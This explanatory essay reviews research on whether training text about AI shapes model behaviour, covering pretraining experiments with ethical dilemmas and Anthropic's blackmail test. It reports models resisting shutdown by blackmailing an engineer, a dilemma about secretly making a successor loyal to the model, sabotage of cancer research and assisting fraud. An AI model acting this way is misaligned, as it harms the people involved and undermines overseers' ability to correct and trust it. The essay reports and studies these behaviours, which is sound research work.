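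Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that training a model on people's fears about AI helps to make it behave in the ways they feared. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to train otherwise similar models on different text and compare them.

### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest commercial models are many times bigger. Each of the four trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI, using a filter that flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training text. The third trained on the ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly, and the fourth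 on the ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible answers. They had used another AI model to write the dilemmas from books, articles and podcasts on AI safety. One came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to it. In it, the model being tested has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own.

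The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers wrote no documents for the remaining dilemmas, which test whether the effect spreads to unfamiliar situations.

| Training text | Bad choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Bad choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
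| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is good evidence that what people write about AI makes small models behave worse, since removing it reduced bad choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. The third row is weaker evidence. Adding millions of documents about bad AI raised the figure by only 6 points, and didn't raise it on the other dilemmas. A model that picked answers at random would choose badly 50 per cent of the time, so a score of 51 could come from a confused model as easily as a hostile one. The fourth row has the largest effect, which carries over to dilemmas the documents didn't cover.

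Post-training changed the results again. The researchers gave all four models the same post-training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be exposed to bad behaviour before post-training can teach it to avoid such behaviour. The improvement doesn't always occur, because some models trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining still behaved worse after post-training.

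These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed safety research and ordinary discussion of AI along with material about HAL, and the added documents included news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. The researchers could afford to train each model only once, so some of the differences may be luck. They also tested the models' choices in written scenarios rather than their actions, since models this small can't carry out a complicated plan.

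### Anthropic and the blackmail test

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave AI models control of a fictional company's e-mail and let them discover that someone was about to shut them down. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

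In May 2026, Anthropic said on X that the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, in Gulf News, quotes the company at greater length, including its admission that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

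In their more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered three explanations. Post-training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the model might have drawn a bad lesson from training meant to improve its abilities. They preferred the third explanation, that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and so gave the model no lessons to apply when it had to act on its own, with access to e-mail. On this account, the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. They wrote that it had "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction.

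They had some evidence for this. In a related test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves but had little effect on its ideas about other AIs.

The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many readers would have found them obviously fictional. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about as much text as a hundred novels, made the model behave significantly better in tests of this kind. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

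This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Silicon Canals similarly noted that Anthropic hadn't proven that science fiction or online writers were the cause. To do so, the company would have to train a model the size of Claude without any fiction about AI and run the blackmail test on it, which would be extremely expensive.

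The researchers got a comparable improvement without stories, using 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faces an ethical problem and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but the rate fell to 3 per cent when the examples also explained the AI's values. This may partly explain why the stories worked, since a story can show a character thinking about what it is doing.

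According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because the company had trained both on similar scenarios. Anthropic also says that fully aligning highly intelligent AI remains unsolved.

### Raccoons in the rocket

Models may also learn from *AI 2027*, which is freely available online. In the interview on jasmi.news, Sun asked Kokotajlo whether models that read it might come to believe that taking over is what models do. He thought this was a silly worry. If a company's AI would seize power because of a story in its training data, he said, the company understands so little about what it is building that something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a Moon rocket, where the engineers should remove the raccoons but the astronauts still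 shouldn't get on.

Later evidence supports him on the second point. Anthropic traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in its own safety training, and the next unfamiliar situation might expose another gap. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A company that had removed every story about an evil computer from its training data might well have had these problems too.

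But his answer works best for a company that would cancel the launch. Companies already sell AI models that they admit they can't fully align, so cheap changes to the training text are worthwhile if they make those models somewhat safer. Tice and colleagues found that they can, at least in small models. Kokotajlo also accepts that developers should remove *AI 2027* from the training data, which they can do without asking anyone to stop writing or reading such stories.

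The experiments give writers little reason to avoid writing about AI. Removing text about AI helped much less than adding text about AI behaving well, and many of the helpful documents described an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it. A novelist could write that story, though one novel would make no measurable difference. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of AI-written text, equivalent to roughly 40,000 novels.
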